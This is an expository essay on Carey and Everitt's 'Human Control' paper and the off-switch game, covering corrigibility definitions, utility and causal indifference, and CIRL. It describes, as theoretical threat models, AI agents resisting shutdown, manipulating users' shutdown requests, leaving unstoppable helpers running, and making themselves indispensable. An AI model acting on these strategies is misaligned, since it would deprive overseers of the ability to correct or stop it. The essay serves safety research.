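# Carey and Everitt's "Human Control" (2023) and the limits of the off-switch game

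## The off-switch game and the problem of safe shutdown

Corrigibility is an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown without resisting, deceiving or manipulating the people in charge. Most of the theory deals with the simplest correction, an instruction to stop. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023), a purely theoretical paper from Oxford University and DeepMind, defines when such an instruction protects the human who gives it and tests earlier proposals against that definition. One of those proposals underlies the off-switch game, a simple model in which a robot can either let its human overseer switch it off or prevent this. In this game, a robot unsure of what the human wants provably has a reason to leave the switch alone. Other researchers had disputed the scope of this result for several years before Carey and Everitt took it up.

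### Why an agent may resist shutdown

An AI system does not need a survival instinct to resist shutdown. Theorists usually model an advanced system as an agent that maximises expected utility. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, weights the numbers by probability, and picks the action with the highest average. For almost any choice of numbers, the agent scores higher if it keeps running than if someone stops it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a household robot that can't fetch the coffee if it has been switched off.

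The same logic applies to correcting an agent's goals. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, considered an agent that maximises a utility function U and then learns that its programmers had meant to give it a different function, U*. The agent still uses U to evaluate a switch to U*. Maximising U* would score poorly on U, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the switch, if necessary by deceiving the programmers.

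Soares and his co-authors called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four informal criteria:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the fault.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents, which must be corrigible too.

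Rewarding an agent for shutting down is hard to get right. Suppose the agent pursues its normal goal until somebody presses the shutdown button, then receives a fixed reward for shutting down. Soares and colleagues proved that if the reward is too low, the agent will make sacrifices to keep the programmers from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will make sacrifices to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. They also rejected penalties for deception, because the agent would still have a motive to influence the programmers and would look for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover. They found no design that met all their requirements and left the problem open.

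### The game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed a different part of the set-up. The robot in this game does not know its objective. The design is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), also known as an assistance game, in which human and robot share a single payoff, the human's utility, but only the human knows what that utility is. The robot has to learn it from what the human does. Hadfield-Menell illustrated the idea with a morning routine in a podcast interview (Filan, 2021). A robot that copied the goals it inferred from watching someone get up would wash its own face and try to drink coffee, whereas a CIRL robot would have the coffee ready for the person. Russell, a co-author of the game, later made the wider case for this approach in *If We Succeed* (2022). He argued that people have very little chance of writing down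 their objectives completely and correctly for a machine at work in the real world, so the machine should treat the objective as uncertain.

In the off-switch game the robot is considering one action, which would give the human utility U. The robot knows only a probability distribution over U. It has three moves:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, for an expected payoff of E[U].
- It can switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
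- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either lets it proceed, for a payoff of U, or switches it off, for a payoff of 0.

In the first case, the human is rational and knows U. The human lets the action go ahead when U is positive and presses the switch when U is negative, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U,0)]. Since max(U,0) is never below U or 0, this expected value is at least E[U] and at least 0, which makes waiting at least as good as both alternatives. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. "The Off-Switch Game" compares this result, its main theorem, to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value, because the human's choice reveals the sign of U to the robot.

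The proof depends on the link between the human's choice and U. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a weighted average of U and 0. The robot could always do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself, so it would have no reason to protect the switch.

A simple example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how much the human's competence matters. Suppose the robot's action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a perfect human to decide has an expected value of 6, because the human blocks the action whenever it is bad. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. The human then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, so the expected value of waiting is 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. The right-hand column repeats the calculation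 for a robot that is 95% sure the action is good.

| | 60% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 9 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Wait, human never errs | 6 | 9.5 |
| Wait, human errs at rate e | 6 − 10e | 9.5 − 10e |
| Waiting beats acting when | e < 0.4 | e < 0.05 |

If a good action would gain as much as a bad one would lose, a robot that leans towards acting should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the robot's probability that the action is bad. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable the human has to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot that is certain of U has reason to defer only to a human who never errs. They did not regard this as a defect in every case. They argued, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

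For the general case they modelled a human who errs often when little is at stake and rarely when much is. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the next best move is

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action proceed and π′ is its slope, so the first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices track U. C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess, and the second term is the loss such overrides would cause if they carried no information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular model of human error, and showed that for any beliefs and any form of human irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

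Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors calculate that the robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthens its incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### Objections and replies before 2023

Three of the four researchers who devised the off-switch game co-wrote its first critical follow-up, *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). In it, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that receives a series of orders and infers from them what the human wants. They proved that the best such robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. If the human is fallible, the robot gradually learns the preferences behind the orders and eventually follows an order only when it is the best one available. They saw this as an argument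 for some disobedience, since a robot that always obeys can never do better than the person commanding it.

That argument assumes that the robot has the right model of human preferences. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model left out features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Superfluous features made the robot more obedient. Milli and colleagues therefore recommended models with too many features over models with too few. They also recommended a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether its model would have led it to follow the first ones anyway. If the check fails, the robot keeps obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience for now.

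Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) had already criticised the same weakness more strongly. In its example, a programming error has flipped a sign in the robot's reward function in 10% of cases. A risky action is really worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human advises. The resulting loss of 50 in 5% of all cases lowers the average by 2.5, which outweighs the best possible gain of 2. Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot interprets the shutdown instruction through the wrong reward function and so draws the wrong conclusion about what the human wants. Whichever value it settles on for the risky action, 2 or 54, is higher than the 0 it would get by shutting down, so it carries on.

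This example does not contradict the off-switch theorem, because the theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are right, and here they are wrong. Carey objected that people want a shutdown button for exactly such cases. If the designers made no mistakes in the reward function or the prior (the probabilities the robot starts from), they hardly need one. Hard-coding the robot to obey the button makes the expected payoff positive again, at 0.9, but only until the robot finds a route on which nobody can press it. The trial period does not catch every fault either. A robot whose software treats two different actions as one will predict the human's choices perfectly and then keep performing the worse of the two. Carey proposed a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify rigorously, that would work even when the rest of the system is badly wrong. Carey thought such a system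 could feasibly be described within the CIRL framework.

The "problem of fully updated deference" concerns what happens when the robot has finished learning. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation themselves, noting that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Using the numbers above, if the robot is 60% sure and the human errs one time in ten, waiting is worth 5, while disabling the switch and finding out the true value of U some other way is worth 6.

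That would do no harm if the robot did discover the human's utility, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *Corrigibility*, expects that it would not. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post that prints an exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, illustrates the worry with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. Because the machine is uncertain about the colour, it has a use for humans until they name one. After that, it learns nothing it counts as relevant from their protests. A capable machine can foresee this point, which gives it a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

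Russell answered that the example assumes its conclusion, since a machine becomes certain of something so bad only if its designers gave the truth a prior probability of zero. With a broad prior, he argued, it would converge on human preferences, acting cautiously and asking permission along the way. Continuing to observe is itself an action, so unless the machine knew that the human would allow it, it would propose it and wait, as in the original game. Russell added that if the prior excluded the true utility function but included one that was 0.1% off, people would still get 99.9% of the value. This last reply measures the error by the value lost, and so assumes that the loss would be small. That is in dispute, because two functions can agree on almost every ordinary outcome and still have very different optima.

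Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops investigating when further evidence is not worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen long before it is certain, and that every learning rule anyone knows how to state would settle on something far from human values. A machine with a perfect rule would not need to be stopped, but it would still not let anyone stop it. Astral Codex Ten took the disagreement to be about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that nothing can correct. Yudkowsky has the stronger argument about the switch itself, because Russell's defence gives reasons to expect that the machine will want the right things, whereas the 2015 criteria were meant for a machine whose designers got something wrong.

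Hadfield-Menell had already told Filan that assistance games are first of all a tool for analysis. Building present-day systems as solutions to these games, he said, would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, because current inference methods cannot track the kinds of uncertainty that a truly advanced system would need. The game's assumptions about the human are no safer. Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that people may fail to recognise when a system should stop, or may recognise it and let the system run to keep its benefits.

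Carey and Everitt accepted that CIRL meets all of the 2015 criteria in some toy problems, but cited the work on irrational humans and inaccurate priors as evidence that it fails in others. They wrote that no existing algorithm made a system accept correction across all plausible toy examples. The field also lacked a general framework for studying corrigibility, a formal definition of it, a rigorous account of why it matters, and an algorithm that achieves it, they wrote. For the framework, they generalized the off-switch game to allow the system any set of decisions and the human any pattern of behaviour. They also separated the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, because a system that has already handed its work to other agents may obey and still not stop.

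## The paper's definition of safe shutdown and what it guarantees

Carey and Everitt call their generalized game a shutdown problem. In it, an AI acts, a human may request shutdown, the AI responds, and the human gains or loses utility. They formalize it as a causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities whose arrows show what affects what. The graph may contain other variables too, but it always includes this chain:

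D1 → H → D2 → S → U

- D1 is what the AI does before the human makes a request.
- H is the request. H = 0 means "shut down" and H = 1 means "carry on".
- D2 is the AI's response.
- S is the shutdown itself. S = 0 means that the AI is off, along with any agents it has created.
- U is the human's utility.

The AI's decisions, D1 and D2, can include flattering the human, hiding a plan or building a copy of itself. The human may follow a bad rule for requesting shutdown. Because S is separate from D2, the model also covers cases where the human unplugs the AI and its decision makes no difference.

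The model has only one request, but it can represent a longer interaction one step at a time, with the AI's current decision as D2 and everything before it as D1. Carey and Everitt think shutdown is probably the key to correcting AI systems in general, since a system that has shut down is unlikely to resist further corrections.

The definitions rely on counterfactuals. Every variable except the two decisions has an equation that determines its value from other variables and some random noise. The AI's policy, its rule for choosing an action from what it observes, determines the two decisions. To compute a counterfactual, one keeps the noise the same, overwrites a variable and recomputes the rest. do(H = 0) means overwriting the request with "shut down", whatever the human would have said. U₀ will stand for the utility the human would have had if the AI had been off.

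A policy is beneficial if E[U] ≥ 0. Zero is the neutral level, and the modeller can set it wherever the situation requires, because adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the human's preferences.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

A shutdown button can fail to protect its user in several ways. Carey (2024) lists an AI avoiding shutdown, unduly influencing whether it is told to shut down, and leaving copies of itself running afterwards. The list is from Carey's doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, which includes the 2023 paper as a chapter. The 2023 paper's definition of safe shutdown has three conditions.

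**Obedience** means that the system certainly shuts down if a shutdown request is made:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.

Obedience also covers requests that would not normally occur. A chatbot so charming that nobody ever asks it to stop is obedient only if it would stop when asked. Because S covers the agents an AI has created, an AI that stops while copies it made keep working is disobedient.

**Vigilance** is a condition on the human, who must request shutdown whenever, on the information available, letting the AI continue is worse in expectation than shutdown. If pa is that information, the condition is

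E[U | pa] < E[U₀ | pa] ⇒ H = 0.

The AI's policy has to ensure with probability 1 that the human is vigilant. Otherwise an obedient AI could escape shutdown by deceiving the human or withholding bad news, so that the human never requests it. The expectations depend on the AI's actual policy, including what it will do later, and not on what the human believes about it. Vigilance permits unnecessary requests, so a human who always asks for shutdown is vigilant without knowing anything. Better information about the AI's plans lets the human stay vigilant with fewer requests.

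**Caution** means that shutting the agent down leaves the human with expected utility of at least zero:

E[U₀] ≥ 0.

Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI takes over a town's power supply and runs it badly, leaving the town 5 units worse off than if it had never had the AI. The AI has also dismantled the old controls, so switching it off would leave the town 10 units worse off. A vigilant human therefore lets it run, and the town is harmed even though the AI never disobeys.

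A policy that meets all three conditions is shutdown instructable. Carey and Everitt also define a weak version, which replaces obedience with a requirement that the AI never ignore a shutdown request that actually occurs (P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0). The charming chatbot could pass this test even if it would refuse a request to stop, because that request might never occur.

### A chatbot that can manipulate its user

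The paper's running example is a highly competent future chatbot, trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. It may be able to steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask to leave. If the user does ask, it may open a new chat window instead of shutting down. The model reduces this to a few equations:

- l is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The user dislikes the conversation if l = 0 and likes it if l = 1.
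- The bot chooses m, with m = 1 if it manipulates the user and m = 0 if it does not.
- The request is h = m XOR l. Without manipulation h equals l, so the user asks to stop exactly when the conversation is unwelcome. Manipulation reverses the request.
- The bot chooses o, and s = o, so it has full control over whether it shuts down.
- The user's utility is u = s(2l − 1). This is 0 if the bot is off, 1 if it is on and welcome, and −1 if it is on and unwelcome.

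Carey and Everitt compare a "respect-obey" policy (m = 0, o = h) with a "manipulate-invert" policy (m = 1, o = 1 − h). The table adds a third policy, "manipulate-obey" (m = 1, o = h), which is not in the paper. All three are cautious because the user's utility is 0 whenever the bot is off.

| Policy | User dislikes it (l = 0) | User likes it (l = 1) | Expected utility | Obedient? | Human vigilant? |
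|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | asks to stop; bot off; 0 | asks to go on; bot on; 1 | 1/2 | yes | yes |
| Manipulate-invert | asks to go on; bot off; 0 | asks to stop; bot on; 1 | 1/2 | no | yes |
| Manipulate-obey | asks to go on; bot on; −1 | asks to stop; bot off; 0 | −1/2 | yes | no |

Obedience alone does not guarantee safe shutdown. In manipulate-obey, the bot does exactly what the user says, but it has already manipulated the user into saying the wrong thing.

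Manipulate-invert gives the user as much utility as respect-obey, and in the same circumstances. The bot knows how it has distorted the request, so it can work out what the user really wants and do that. It fails only on obedience, since it always keeps running when asked to stop. Its confused user still counts as vigilant because vigilance is defined relative to the bot's actual policy. When the conversation is unwelcome, this bot shuts down anyway, so the user's failure to ask for shutdown does no harm.

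A chatbot that always shuts down, whatever the user says, also passes all three tests, with an expected utility of 0. The definition sets a minimum standard of safety and does not require the system to be useful.

### Why an instructable policy cannot harm the human on average

The paper's first result, Proposition 6, is that every shutdown instructable policy is beneficial. The proof compares the policy with shutdown separately for each state of the human's information.

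1. Take any information pa on which continuing looks worse than shutdown, so that E[U | pa] < E[U₀ | pa]. By vigilance, the human requests shutdown.
2. By obedience, the AI shuts down. The human therefore gets exactly what shutdown would have given, and E[U | pa] = E[U₀ | pa].
3. On any other information, E[U | pa] ≥ E[U₀ | pa], because otherwise step 1 would have applied.
4. Averaging over everything the human might know gives E[U] ≥ E[U₀]. The AI's response comes after the human has received the information, so forcing a shutdown does not alter how likely each pa is.
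5. By caution, E[U₀] ≥ 0. Therefore E[U] ≥ 0.

Step 2 contradicts the inequality in step 1, so the bad case never arises with an obedient AI and a vigilant human. This is because the expectation already includes the shutdown that the human's request would cause. Caution is needed only in step 5. Without caution, the human still does at least as well as under shutdown, but shutdown itself may be terrible, as in the town with the dismantled controls.

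The guarantee covers only the average outcome, so an instructable AI can still do harm on a particular occasion if what the human knew was not enough reason to stop it. Good information is not enough either, because vigilance also requires the human to draw the right conclusion from it.

### Systems that stop without an instruction

Shutdown instructability depends on constant supervision, which may be impractical, so Carey and Everitt define an alternative called shutdown alignment. A system is shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever shutdown is better for the human, whether or not anyone has told it to. In the notation above, if E[U | pa] < E[U₀ | pa], then P(S = 0 | pa) = 1. Like a vigilant human, an aligned system may err towards too many shutdowns. By the reasoning in step 2, the definition is equivalent to requiring that the system is never worse than shutdown in expectation, given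 any information the human might have. In practice, such a system would typically infer the human's preferences from earlier interactions or other data.

A shutdown-aligned policy that is also cautious is beneficial (Proposition 8). The proof is the same as before, except that the system shuts down by definition, without needing a request. Every shutdown-instructable policy is also shutdown aligned (Proposition 9), because steps 1 and 2 show that it stops when it should. The converse is false, since manipulate-invert is shutdown aligned (it turns itself off whenever the user dislikes the conversation) but not shutdown instructable.

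Theorem 10 gives conditions under which an aligned policy must be at least weakly instructable. The AI must not shut down every time, its response must reliably determine whether it shuts down, it must be cautious, and it must be uncertain about the human's values. Carey and Everitt explain that uncertainty matters because shutdown may be the better option if the human is not vigilant or requests shutdown. An AI that overrides a request without being able to rule this out will sometimes run when it should have stopped, so it is not aligned. The theorem doesn't apply to manipulate-invert because the bot isn't uncertain. It knows that its manipulated user likes the conversation when the user asks it to stop.

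The formal condition is much stronger than this explanation. If there is any chance that the human will request shutdown, the AI has to think that shutdown might be better after everything it could observe, including a request to carry on. Respect-obey does not satisfy this, because an unmanipulated "carry on" shows that the user likes the conversation. No aligned policy can satisfy all the conditions if the human might ever request shutdown. An AI that doesn't always shut down must run after some observation, and if shutdown might be better even then, it will sometimes run when it should not. That leaves only policies under which no shutdown request ever comes, and those are trivially weakly obedient because there is no request to disobey. The informal argument for obeying a request under uncertainty is sound, but the theorem as stated does not cover policies under which a shutdown request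 might come, which are the cases people would want it to cover.

### If the human had wanted something else

Expected utility alone gives no reason to prefer respect-obey to manipulate-invert in the chatbot example. The two differ when the human's values change. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposed that people want corrigible systems because such systems are non-obstructive, meaning that having the system is no worse than shutting it down, across a range of values the human might have had. Michael Dennis suggested in a comment that corrigibility might be the only way to achieve non-obstruction. Carey and Everitt set out to test both ideas formally.

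Carey and Everitt define non-obstruction by holding the AI's policy fixed and replacing two equations, one for the human's utility and one for the human's requests. The requests change to match the new utility function, since a user who comes to like a chatbot will probably stop asking it to leave. The policy weakly outperforms shutdown if E[U] ≥ E[U₀] after the change, and it is non-obstructive if this holds for every change under consideration.

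Some changes to the human's values would make the test unfair to any AI, because the human might pay less attention and miss a danger that the AI had done nothing to hide. Carey and Everitt therefore restrict the test to changes that preserve vigilance, meaning that the human remains vigilant in every circumstance where they were vigilant before.

Theorem 14 states that a policy is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under all changes that preserve vigilance. One direction follows almost directly from Proposition 6. The change preserves vigilance by assumption. It also preserves obedience, which concerns what the AI does when someone overwrites the request with "shut down" and doesn't depend on how the human usually makes requests or on the resulting utility. Steps 1 to 4 of the earlier proof then give E[U] ≥ E[U₀].

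For the other direction, Carey and Everitt show how to choose values under which any policy that fails either condition does worse than shutdown:

- If the human sometimes fails to request shutdown when it is needed, they change the utility function so that the human suffers a large loss whenever the AI runs in a situation that called for shutdown. The human is vigilant in exactly the same circumstances as before, but a large enough loss makes the policy worse than shutdown.
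- If the AI would disobey in some situation, they have the human request shutdown in that situation and attach a large loss to disobedience. Again, a large enough loss makes the policy worse than shutdown.

Carey and Everitt conclude that the theorem partly confirms Dennis's conjecture. Non-obstruction requires obedience and vigilance but not caution, so a non-obstructive AI can still make itself indispensable. They also think the theorem justifies their strict definition, since even a rare lapse in vigilance, or disobedience to a request that would never normally occur, leaves some possible human worse off. That argument depends on including people for whom a single act of disobedience would be arbitrarily bad. Over a narrower range of human values, a slightly imperfect system might obstruct nobody.

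Shutdown alignment does not guarantee non-obstruction, even under changes that preserve vigilance (Proposition 15). Suppose the chatbot's user makes the same requests as before but now cares only about being obeyed, gaining 1 if the bot obeys and losing 1 if it does not. Respect-obey scores 1, while manipulate-invert scores −1 because it always does the opposite of what the user asks. A bot that is always off happens to comply half the time and averages 0, so manipulate-invert is worse for this user than shutdown.

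Alignment might still guarantee non-obstruction if the changes were restricted in some other way. Carey and Everitt reply that instructability would then guarantee it too, because every instructable policy is aligned. Instructable systems are therefore safe across a wider range of human values than systems that are merely aligned. This is the paper's main reason for preferring a system that follows instructions to one that only acts on its model of what people want.

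### How the definition differs from the 2015 criteria

Shutdown instructability covers three of the four informal criteria that Soares et al. set for corrigibility. An obedient AI assists with its own shutdown. It must also keep the shutdown mechanism working, because a shutdown request has to lead to an actual shutdown, and any agents it has created must stop too.

The ban on manipulation carries over only partly. An AI that is cautious and ensures vigilance cannot avoid shutdown through threats, deception or withholding information. It can still influence the human's moods, preferences and instructions about other matters if it does enough good to make up for the harm. Carey and Everitt give the example of an AI that cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. If the net effect is positive, a vigilant human has no need to shut it down. An instructable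 AI might even manipulate someone into being vigilant.

The 2015 criteria also refer to what the agent attempts, so formalizing them directly would require a theory of intent. Shutdown instructability depends only on the agent's behaviour and its consequences. According to Carey and Everitt, this makes it easier to test, because the tester doesn't need access to the system's internals or have to assume that the system maximises a utility function. However, a system can pass by luck. A chatbot that intends to manipulate its user is shutdown instructable if its attempts always fail and it meets the other conditions.

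The result of a test also depends on both the system and the human. A chatbot with the same policy could be shutdown instructable with a user who sees through its flattery but not with one who falls for it.

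## Four algorithms tested against the definition

Carey and Everitt's definition describes what a safe system does, but not how to build one, so they tested whether three earlier algorithms and one of their own would produce such a system. The earlier algorithms meet the definition only under strong assumptions. The new one meets it by construction, but needs information that designers do not have.

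### Utility indifference

A fixed reward for shutting down makes an agent either resist shutdown or seek it. Utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2010, uses an adjustable reward instead. The designer supplies two reward functions, R_N for the agent's normal task and R_S for its behaviour after a shutdown request. If the request comes, the agent receives R_S plus a compensation:

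f = E[R_N | H = 1] − E[R_S | H = 0].

This is the difference between what the agent expects if it may carry on and what it expects if it must stop. Its total expected reward is then

P(H = 1) · E[R_N | H = 1] + P(H = 0) · (E[R_S | H = 0] + f) = E[R_N | H = 1].

The probability of a request has dropped out, so the agent gains nothing by making one more or less likely. (The paper's pseudocode has R_N where R_S belongs in the last step. Only R_S produces the behaviour that the text describes.)

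Proposition 16 sets R_S to a penalty of k if the system is still running. For a large enough k, the agent is weakly shutdown instructable, meaning that it obeys every request that actually occurs, provided that:

1. the human stays vigilant whenever the agent's early behaviour, D1, is the best for its task on the assumption that no shutdown request will come;
2. after any such early behaviour, the agent is still able to carry out a request;
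3. whatever the agent does, there is some chance of a shutdown request and some chance of a request to carry on;
4. every policy is cautious.

The proposition assumes vigilance and caution, which are two of the three parts of the definition. The algorithm itself contributes only the third, the agent's willingness to obey, through a large k that outweighs anything the agent could gain by ignoring a request.

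The agent can easily lose the ability to obey a shutdown request, because it plans its early behaviour as if no request will come and so has no reason to preserve that ability. For example, if building a helper that nobody can switch off would raise the task reward from 10 to 11 (these numbers are not from the paper), the agent would build it. When a shutdown request arrived, the agent would be willing to stop, but the helper would keep running.

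In his 2017 paper on CIRL, Carey found a similar weakness in a simpler version, which calculates the compensation only when the agent reaches a point where somebody can press the button. That agent accepts shutdown if avoiding the button would leave it slightly worse off, but avoids the button if doing so brings a slight gain, perhaps from putting the button's hardware to another use.

### Causal indifference

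In 2016 Jessica Taylor proposed a variant in which the agent maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

The agent looks for a single policy that does well in two hypothetical worlds, one where the human's request is overwritten with "carry on" and one where it is overwritten with "shut down". In this calculation, the agent's actions cannot affect the request, so it still has no incentive to influence the human's choice. But its early behaviour is the same in both worlds, so it also has to prepare for shutdown. With a penalty of 100 for still running after a shutdown request, building the helper scores 11 − 100 = −89 and not building it scores 10, so the agent does not build it.

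Proposition 17 therefore needs only two conditions. For every sufficiently large k, the policies that maximise this objective must ensure vigilance and be cautious, and at least one obedient policy must exist. Proposition 16 has the much stronger requirement that obedience remain possible after every opening that is best for the task. Proposition 17 also has a stronger conclusion, that the agent is fully shutdown instructable. Because its objective includes a shutdown request whether or not one would ever occur, the agent would stop even for a user who would never normally ask.

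Both propositions still assume that the human stays vigilant. In the paper's Example 25, this assumption fails for both algorithms. A user likes the system (l = 1) or dislikes it (l = 0) with equal probability. The system can manipulate the user (m = 1), and its task reward, which applies only when the user asks it to carry on, includes a bonus γ > 0 for manipulating. When the manipulation works (e = 1), which happens half the time, a user who wants the system off fails to say so. A utility-indifferent agent plans as if the user will ask it to carry on, and in that case manipulation adds γ. A causally indifferent agent also plans for a shutdown request, but manipulation doesn't reduce its reward in that case. Both agents therefore manipulate the user and then obey the user's request. The manipulate-obey chatbot fails in the same way.

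Both agents manipulate the user for a benefit other than avoiding shutdown, and the distorted request is a side effect. Carey's thesis distinguishes an "instrumental control incentive", which an agent has if it gains by influencing something, from an "impact incentive", which also covers influence that is a side effect. Indifference removes only the instrumental control incentive.

The equations printed with Example 25 do not match this story. They are h = l AND (m OR e) for the request and u = s(3l − 4) for the user's utility, where s = 1 if the system is running. Under these equations, manipulation makes the user's requests more accurate, and even a user who likes the system is worse off when it runs. The paper gives the expected utility under manipulation as −1/4, but the equations give −1/2. Carey's thesis reprints the equations unchanged.

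A repair that is not in the paper restores both the story and the −1/4:

h = l OR (m AND e), u = s(4l − 3).

A welcome system is now worth 1 and an unwelcome one −3. The paper's text gives −4 for the unwelcome system, which does not fit this repair. Under manipulation, the system runs for everyone who likes it (half of all users) and for half of those who dislike it (a quarter of all users). The expected utility is 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · (−3) = −1/4, compared with 1/2 if the system leaves users alone. The example's conclusion still holds, because both agents manipulate to get the bonus γ, and the repair does not change their rewards.

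### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

CIRL maximises a simpler objective, the human's expected utility E[U], while learning what the human values. Carey and Everitt introduce it as perhaps a more elegant way to keep an agent from undermining the human's vigilance, since an agent that pursues the human's goals should have no reason to deceive.

The chatbot case shows a gap in this reasoning, although the paper does not state it. Respect-obey and manipulate-invert both give the user 1/2 on average, the maximum for any policy, so CIRL is indifferent between them. If manipulation also gave the user some tiny benefit, for instance because flattery is pleasant, CIRL would manipulate the user and then do the opposite of what the user asked.

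#### When CIRL is shutdown aligned

CIRL therefore aims at shutdown alignment, which requires the system to stop when it should but not to follow instructions. Proposition 18 states that CIRL is aligned if:

1. the system can work out the human's values with certainty from what it has observed by the time it responds to the request;
2. its response determines whether it shuts down;
3. the human never requests shutdown when letting the system run would be better;
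4. the system knows everything that the human's request is based on, apart from the human's values, which the first condition covers.

The proof depends on what a vigilant human with the same values and information would request. The system knows both, so it can work this out. If such a human would certainly ask for shutdown, then shutdown is the better option, and a system that maximises the human's utility shuts down.

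The conditions are sufficient for shutdown alignment but not necessary. Manipulate-invert violates the third, because its confused user asks for shutdown exactly when the conversation is welcome, but it is still shutdown aligned. The first and fourth conditions are demanding because together they require a system to know the human's mind completely. Such a system also has the least need of a shutdown instruction.

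#### Certainty and uncertainty

Carey and Everitt combine Proposition 18 with Theorem 10, under which an aligned system that is uncertain about the human's values must be weakly instructable. They say this explains how CIRL can lead to instructability. But Proposition 18 requires the system to be certain about the human's values when it responds, while Theorem 10 requires it to be uncertain at that same moment. A system that knows the human's values and information also knows whether shutdown is better, so it cannot remain unsure after every observation. Theorem 10 as stated also covers only policies under which no shutdown request ever comes, and Proposition 18 does not extend it to other policies. The two results together therefore do not show that a CIRL system will obey a request.

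Theorem 10 would be false if it required uncertainty only before the request arrives, as in the off-switch game, where the robot is uncertain until the human decides and learns from the decision. Respect-obey would then meet the theorem's conditions, but so would manipulate-invert, which is also uncertain about the user until it hears the request. Uncertainty gives a system a reason to listen to the human, but the system obeys only if it takes the request at face value, and a system that has distorted the request has no reason to do that.

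#### A wrong guess about manipulation

Example 26 adds a wrong prior. A user is equally likely to want the system off (l = 0), service 1 or service 2. The system decides whether to manipulate the user, then hears a report h, where h = 0 is a request for shutdown. It then chooses a response d, which is 0 (shutdown), 1 or 2.

Users who have not been manipulated report accurately. Manipulation shifts the report in a cycle, and the system has to guess how far. In model A it moves one step, so that 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 2 and 2 becomes 0. In model B it moves two steps. (The paper's text describes the second user as always accurate, but its equation and the response it recommends both assume a two-step shift.)

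The printed utility is

u = s(2[d = l] + m − 1),

where [d = l] is 1 if the response matches what the user wants and 0 if it does not. A correct service is worth 1 without manipulation and 2 with it. A system that leaves the user alone and follows the report earns 1 in two cases out of three, an average of 2/3. A system that manipulates the user and correctly undoes the shift earns 2 in the same two cases, an average of 4/3. If CIRL is confident that it knows the shift, it manipulates.

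Now suppose that it is confident in model A and model B is true. It undoes a one-step shift when the real shift was two steps, and gets every user wrong:

| User wants | User reports | System infers and does | Utility as printed | Utility as repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off (0) | 2 | runs service 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Service 1 | 0 (shut down) | runs service 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Service 2 | 1 | shuts down | 0 | 0 |
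| Average | | | 0 | −2/3 |

The paper gives the average as −2/3 and concludes that the user would be better off with the system shut down. The printed formula gives 0, exactly as good as shutdown, because the bonus for manipulation cancels the loss from an unwanted service. Carey's thesis has the same formula and the same −2/3. The last column of the table uses a repair that is not in the paper, which pays the bonus only when the service is right:

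u = s((2 + m)[d = l] − 1).

This repair leaves the 2/3 and the 4/3 unchanged and produces the stated −2/3. Even with the printed formula, CIRL's mistake deprives the user of the 2/3 that the respectful policy would have earned. The stronger claim, that CIRL does worse than shutdown, depends on the repair.

In the repaired example, CIRL manipulates the user only if it gives model A a probability p above 2/3. By its own estimate, manipulation is worth 2p − 2/3 if it acts on model A, while the respectful policy is worth 2/3. The paper requires only that CIRL consider model A the more likely of the two, which is not enough. A defender of CIRL could fairly blame the prior, since a system with justified confidence would help its users on average by manipulating them.

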